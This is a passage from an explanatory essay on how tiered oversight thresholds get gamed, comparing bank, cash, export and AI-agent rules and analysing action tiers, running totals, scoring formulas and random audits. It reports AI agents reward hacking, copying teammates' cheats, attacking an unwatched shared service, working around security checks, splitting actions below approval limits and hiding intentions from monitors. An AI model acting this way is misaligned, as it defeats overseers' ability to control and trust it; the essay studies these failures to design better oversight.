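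This shift resembles how firms move an activity when a rule closes one route. However, the total fell by about three quarters, so the models may simply have obeyed the ban on web searches more reliably than the other bans, and may not have been looking for a replacement.

The behaviour of other agents can matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work but it was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. This may help explain why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face once others had started it. It also suggests that catching one cheat is not enough if other agents have already seen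 it.

### Did the agents look for the least-watched route?

In the July incident, agents found a channel that nobody was watching and used it for days in pursuit of a score. This leaves little doubt that agents can do so, but it is much harder to show that they chose the channel because nobody was watching.

There is some evidence that the agents thought about oversight. Many wanted to hide their cheating from the scorer, and METR's searches found frequent reasoning about how to get past automated security checks. But these efforts were mostly aimed at whatever check blocked the agent's next step. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak, although GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the searches and may have missed or played down some of it.

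The agents also knew little about who was checking what. They spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, and they made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read elsewhere in the company. An agent that had worked out OpenAI's tiers of oversight would have worried less about the scorer and more about its own reasoning, unless it also knew that the monitors were not running. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents knew this. Language models can find gaps in legal texts they are given, but these agents apparently had no description of OpenAI's monitoring to search.

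A simpler explanation fits most of the evidence. The agents had tasks they could not solve, a strong drive to get a passing score, and a shared service within reach. They might have used that service even if OpenAI had been watching it. OpenAI could test this by repeating the evaluation in a properly sealed environment and telling half of the agents that staff monitor the shared service.

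## How tier boundaries can be drawn: the cases compared

In each of the nine cases, overseers sorted activity by a proxy for its risk, and risky activity ended up in a lower tier or could easily do so.

| Case | Proxy | Way of moving down | Who moved | Repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank size rules | Total assets | Staying just below the threshold | Banks | Higher thresholds, four categories | Lighter supervision of growing banks, bunching at the new thresholds |
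| Cash reports | Amount of cash | Splitting | Depositors | One-day totals, a crime of splitting | Identity checks on small transactions, seizures of lawful money |
| Bank conduits | Legal owner of the assets, type of guarantee | Relocation and relabelling | Banks | Assets back on the balance sheet, guarantees count for more | More capital behind ordinary lending |
| AI chip exports | Chip speed and connections | Redesign, then renting abroad | Nvidia and Chinese companies | Density limit, notification zone, licences for rental | Lost sales and delays for exporters |
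| EU high-risk AI | Intended purpose | Relabelling and splitting (expected) | Nobody yet, as the duties start in December 2027 | Joint assessment of linked systems | Full duties for modules that would be exempt alone |
| AI training thresholds | Training compute | Drift | Nobody | Power to designate models (EU), yearly review (California) | More official judgement, less certainty |
| Tax law | Legal form of a transaction | Combining provisions | Taxpayers and their advisers | Economic substance doctrine | Uncertainty for honest taxpayers |
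| Claude Code | Kind of action | Standing permissions | Users | A classifier in place of most prompts | Some dangerous actions missed, some harmless ones blocked |
| OpenAI's test agents | Isolation from the internet | Drift, then an unwatched channel | OpenAI chose the tier, agents found the channel | Monitoring based on a model's capability | More computing, pauses for false alarms |

The cases differ most in intent. Waldemar Ratzlaf admitted splitting his cash to avoid a report, whereas nobody set out to weaken the compute thresholds, and Claude Code's users mostly wanted fewer interruptions. The motives of OpenAI's agents are harder to establish. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies criminology to 18 incidents involving AI agents and separates evidence of what an agent did from evidence of why. Intent affects which repairs can work. A ban on deliberate splitting does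 not address drift, and it is hard to enforce against an agent whose purpose nobody can establish. The density limit on chips and the one-day total for cash work regardless of motive.

The cases also differ in speed. Regulators took about six years to end the lighter treatment of conduits and three to act on chip rental, whereas OpenAI's agents organised their attack in less than a week. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe agents that failed to retrieve public data in the ordinary way and then probed the providers' systems for weaknesses. A yearly review of thresholds may be enough for banks, but a boundary for agents has to work before an action takes effect.

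Penalties also work differently for AI agents. A bank or a taxpayer can weigh a possible fine against the money it expects to make, but an AI agent has no money of its own to lose.

### Gradual steps and extra proxies

Raising the burden gradually removes the range of sizes in which growing leaves a firm worse off. Bank data weakly support this, since bunching after 2019 grew less at $250 billion than at $100 billion, where the rules change more. The Federal Reserve has also proposed smaller jumps in its capital surcharge for the largest banks, and EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the Fed was preparing to finalize the surcharge rules. Gradual steps make rules more complicated, and they don't suit requirements that can't be divided, such as holding an export licence.

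A second proxy can help or hurt, depending on how the rule combines it with the first. If a product must meet both conditions to enter the upper tier, a company can stay out by changing whichever is cheaper to change, as Nvidia did when it slowed the A100's interconnect. If meeting either condition is enough, the company has to change both. But each condition that is sufficient by itself also brings in some harmless products and gives overseers one more thing to measure.

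Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest a different proxy for AI agents. They would measure how rigidly an agent holds to its preferences, how independently it works and how long it persists with a goal, and set lower limits in sensitive fields. Persistence is clearly relevant, since many agents in Boundary-Bench and at OpenAI kept working on tasks they could not solve. Boddy and Joseph would measure all three qualities using a model's internal activity, which they expect to be harder to manipulate than its outputs. They have not tested whether these measurements work.

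### Aggregation and substance tests

Aggregation rules reduce the gains from splitting without requiring anyone to prove a motive. They differ in what they add together. The cash rule adds up cash by person and day, the November chip rule needs a definition of linked data centres, and the European Commission's draft on split systems groups modules by the decision they influence. A wider grouping leaves less room for splitting but brings in more unrelated activity.

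A substance test depends on purpose or effect, so it can cover a scheme that nobody foresaw. But people can't always tell which tier they are in, and officials need evidence of purpose, which may be especially scarce when AI agents are involved. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, and that an agent's explanation of its choice can be plausible but wrong. A company may therefore be unable to tell an authority why its agent took a particular step.

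Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, also argue that the EU AI Act covers both too much and too little. Duties that suit credit scoring may not suit content moderation, while tools for making deepfakes do not fit neatly into the high-risk category. The EU has partly addressed deepfakes by banning the generation of sexual images of people without their consent. But legislators had to add that ban separately, and a list of purposes will keep needing such additions.

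### Notification zones, updating and the default tier

A notification zone lets overseers see products just below the main boundary and object before those products spread. Companies have to wait, and overseers need staff to read the notices. Products can still fall below the zone's lower edge, as Nvidia's H20 did.

Updating thresholds on a schedule corrects drift if the index used tracks risk. *2.25.26 Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) objects that US banks are crossing thresholds because of inflation and economic growth, not because they have become riskier. In January 2026, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve suggested linking the thresholds to nominal GDP, or national output unadjusted for inflation. According to Risk.net's *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, five banks would leave Category III. The $100 billion threshold would rise to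 about $142 billion, and the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion.

The choice of index matters more as time passes. If prices rise by 2.5% a year and nominal GDP by 4.5%, a $100 billion threshold reaches $128 billion after ten years when tied to prices and $155 billion when tied to GDP. Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' trade publication, prefers GDP because a bank's importance depends on its size relative to the economy. Relative size is a reasonable measure of how much damage a failure could do, but a weak indicator of how likely a failure is, because it doesn't reflect risks such as Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits.

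Updating is harder for training compute, because estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient differ widely.

Overseers can also place everything in the high tier until someone makes a case for a lower one. The burden of proof then falls on whoever knows most about the activity, and the high tier covers activities that nobody thought of when writing the rule. The EU does this for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations. This approach delays harmless activity. The AI systems that appliedAI could not classify would start in the high tier, for instance. A high default also works only if reviewers can handle the requests it generates, and Claude Code users developed approval fatigue.

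### Tiers for an agent's single actions

An AI agent may read a file, send an email and pay a bill during one task, so a single tier for the whole agent is crude. In *Agentic Accountability*, Bahidika (2026) instead assigns a tier to each action based on its stakes (how much harm it could do if it is a mistake) and its reversibility (how easily someone can undo it).

| Tier | Oversight | Example from customer service |
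|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Logging and occasional audits | Looking up an order |
| Notify | The user hears about it at once and can revoke it | Sending a standard reply |
| Approve | A person approves it beforehand | Issuing a refund |
| Forbid | Banned, or several people must authorise it | Changing a legal agreement |

The same kind of action can fall into different tiers depending on context. An email sent inside a test environment might need only logging, while one sent from an executive's account might need approval. Bahidika puts changes to the agent's own oversight settings in the forbidden tier.

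When tiers depend partly on reversibility, developers have a good reason to make actions easier to undo. If an agent moves deleted files to a folder the user can restore them from, deletion can drop to a lower tier because it has become less dangerous. The makers of 17.9-inch arrows, by contrast, changed the proxy, length, and left the product much as it was.

The definitions still need work. Bahidika's forbidden tier covers actions that are "catastrophic or irreversible", and the paper elsewhere gives sending an email as an example of an irreversible action. Taken literally, the definition would forbid every email, yet the examples for the notify tier include non-critical emails.

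Bahidika also applied the tiers to 177 past AI incidents. Independent annotators had already labelled the incidents for harm and autonomy, and Bahidika converted their labels into tiers. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.58 to 0.77.

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the incidents, a kappa of 0.58 means two annotators put 79% of them in the same tier.

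Agreement would probably be lower in practice, because these annotators knew what harm had followed, while an overseer has to choose a tier before the agent acts. The exercise also can't show that the tiers would prevent harm. Bahidika's conversion automatically put every incident with the most serious harm label in the forbidden tier, and it used the agent's autonomy instead of reversibility.

### Eight refunds of $90

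If software checks each action separately, an agent can do in several steps what it would not be allowed to do in one. Bahidika calls this tier laundering: low-tier actions add up to a result that belongs in a higher tier. An agent can do this unintentionally, just by working through a list, although the name suggests intent.

Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100 automatically and requires approval for larger ones. A customer returns eight items that cost $90 each, and the agent refunds them one at a time. The shop pays out $720 without approval, although a single refund of $720 would have needed it.

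Bahidika proposes keeping running totals of an agent's recent actions, such as the money it has spent and the changes it has made. The software would apply the strictest of three results to each new action: the action's own tier, the tier of any known pattern that the recent actions match, and a requirement for approval if a total has passed its limit. If the shop sets a limit of $300 on total refunds, the fourth refund needs approval.

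| Refund | Running total | Limit per refund only | With a $300 running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 2 | $180 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 3 | $270 | Automatic | Automatic |
| 4 | $360 | Automatic | Approval |
| 8 | $720 | Automatic | Approval |

The shop still pays $270 before anyone looks. A lower limit would reduce that sum but interrupt more ordinary work.

Deciding whose refunds to add together is harder. If the total covers everything the agent does, eight customers who each return a faulty $90 kettle will trigger the need for approval. If the total covers one customer, those eight get their money without delay, but a customer with two accounts gets two totals. And if the shop runs three agents with separate totals, together they can pay out $810 without approval. A total for each customer, shared by all the agents, would suit this shop best. Bahidika's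 version keeps totals for each session, so they might reset when a new session begins.

An action budget is simpler. The agent stops after spending a set amount of money or time, or after making a set number of tool calls, until a person renews the budget. The budget needs no list of known patterns, but it interrupts harmless and harmful work equally.

Bahidika has not tested the running-total rule, so nobody knows how many ordinary tasks it would interrupt or how many harmful sequences it would miss.

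### How a scoring formula creates a gap

Some proposals rate a whole agent by combining several qualities into one score. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, suggest this formula for financial institutions:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm a wrong output could cause. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score, capped at 20, adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data and 5 for each tool that does something irreversible, such as a wire transfer, with other tools in between. An agent enters the middle tier at an overall score of 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5.

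An agent with impact 2, autonomy 3 and the maximum tool score gets

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 3.6 + 8 = 11.6

which puts it in the lowest tier. Four tools with irreversible effects are enough to reach the maximum. An agent that can send wire transfers, with a person reading its logs once a day, could therefore get the lightest testing, which checks only its outputs.

The cap on the tool score limits how far a large number of tools can raise an agent's ranking. One agent in the paper has 60 read-only tools and only searches logs and documents. Adding up its tools would rank it near the top, but with the cap it scores 9.2. Narayanan and Nagaraj present the cap as a defence against gaming. But because the cap applies to all tools together, 40 read-only tools count for as much as four that send wire transfers.

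The formula relies on the impact score to tell such agents apart. The business unit that owns the agent assigns this score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. The results for an agent with autonomy 3 and the maximum tool score are as follows.

| Impact | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6 | Lowest |
| 3 | 13.4 | Lowest |
| 4 | 15.2 | Middle |
| 10 | 26.0 | Middle |

An owner who wants lighter testing has a reason to choose 3 instead of 4. An honest owner would probably score a wire-transfer agent much higher, because the guidance assigns 10 to agents with direct access to trading or credit systems and no human confirmation. But even an impact of 10 would not put this agent in the top tier.

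In a weighted sum, low scores can make up for a high one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) avoids this by scoring an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve qualities and putting it in the top tier if any score is 3. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 has a low average, 14 ÷ 12 = 1.17, but still goes in the top tier. The wire-transfer agent would also go there, because it can carry out transactions that nobody can reverse.

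The drawback is a crowded top tier. Long-term memory alone earns a 3, so an assistant that remembers last month's meetings would be in the same tier as an agent that trades stocks. If most agents reach the top tier, reviewers will again divide their attention almost evenly.

ARC also gives a group of agents the tier of its highest member, so a company can't hide one risky agent among many harmless ones, though it might respond by describing one group as two. The rule also doesn't add up what the agents do, so eight low-tier agents that each refund $90 are still a low-tier group, even though, like OpenAI's agents, they can do more together than alone. It would be safer to treat the highest member's tier as a minimum and apply running totals to the whole group.

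### Random audits of the lowest tier

Any boundary will leave some harmful actions in the lowest tier, and overseers can look for them by checking a random sample. If they check a share *a* of all actions, and *n* of the actions are bad, the chance that they check at least one bad action is

1 − (1 − a)^n

| Bad actions | 2% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
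| 50 | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 87% | More than 99.9% |

A small audit can find repeated problems but will often miss rare ones. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. An audit of 2% would have covered two or three runs and probably missed all ten. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% in the runs behind two cases that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, and even a sample that large would miss a single bad action four times out of five. Audits therefore suit a tier where one bad action does little damage, but they can't replace approval for irreversible actions.

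The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a bad action when they see it. If they recognise only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, a 2% audit has a 29% chance of finding at least one of 100 bad actions, instead of 87%.

A clean audit provides limited reassurance. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, reviewers who check 2% read 200. If they find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the actions are bad, which still allows almost 150 a day.

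Reviewers can use their time better by checking larger actions more often. Suppose the shop reviews every refund of $200 or more, and reviews smaller ones with a probability equal to the amount divided by $200. A $90 refund then has a 45% chance of review, and the chance of reviewing at least one of the eight is more than 99%. Dividing the $720 into 72 refunds of $10 would lower that chance only to 97.5%. Reviewers would check 3.6 refunds on average in both cases, so splitting gains very little. This replaces an all-or-nothing requirement with a gradual one, though some customers would wait for small refunds to be reviewed.

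### Fines for firms, limits for agents

Detection deters a firm if the expected fine is larger than the gain. If a firm has an 18% chance of being caught for a breach that earns it $1 million, and keeps the money either way, the fine has to exceed about $5.5 million before the breach stops paying.

Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Developers might be able to make an agent care about its own money, but it would then have a reason to put its interests ahead of its user's. An agent that valued its freedom might resist a shutdown. Kolt adds that many failures come from a lack of competence, which the threat of a penalty does not fix.

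Others are more hopeful about penalties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that AIs with property would have something to lose, so sanctions could deter them as they deter companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the objection that agents feel no fear by pointing out that they still pursue particular results. On this view, a penalty could matter to an agent if it got in the way of the agent's goal.

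But the agent would also have to foresee the penalty and take it into account. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes it as unclear whether threatened sanctions would deter agents, and Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in their incident records that corresponds to classical deterrence, which depends on expecting punishment. The best evidence for deterrence may be the fall in cheating under Kouremetis's strictest instructions, but clearer rules may explain that fall just as well as the threat of failure does.

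Until there is better evidence, detecting a breach should lead to tighter limits or retraining. Tighter limits work even if the agent is indifferent to them. For example, the shop could require approval for all its agent's refunds for a month. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests restrictions that become stricter after repeated breaches, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing an agent's standing in proportion to a breach and restoring it after a remedy. Tighter limits slow work down, and they have to apply to every copy of the agent, or another copy can repeat the breach.

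Retraining can correct the model that all the copies share, but it can also make misconduct harder to see. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which models penalised for openly reasoning about misconduct learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving. Developers should therefore keep the signals they use for monitoring separate from the ones they penalise in training.

They can also remove some of the pressure that leads to breaches. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend giving agents an approved way to stop when a task looks impossible, and they report that OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely. This might have helped in the July incident.

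Fines remain useful against the firms that build and run agents, since those firms control the agents' training, permissions and monitoring. But Reed and colleagues warn that a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors thoroughly collects evidence against itself. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring random audits and fining firms more for skipping them than for breaches they find and report themselves. The UK's data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond to a breach.
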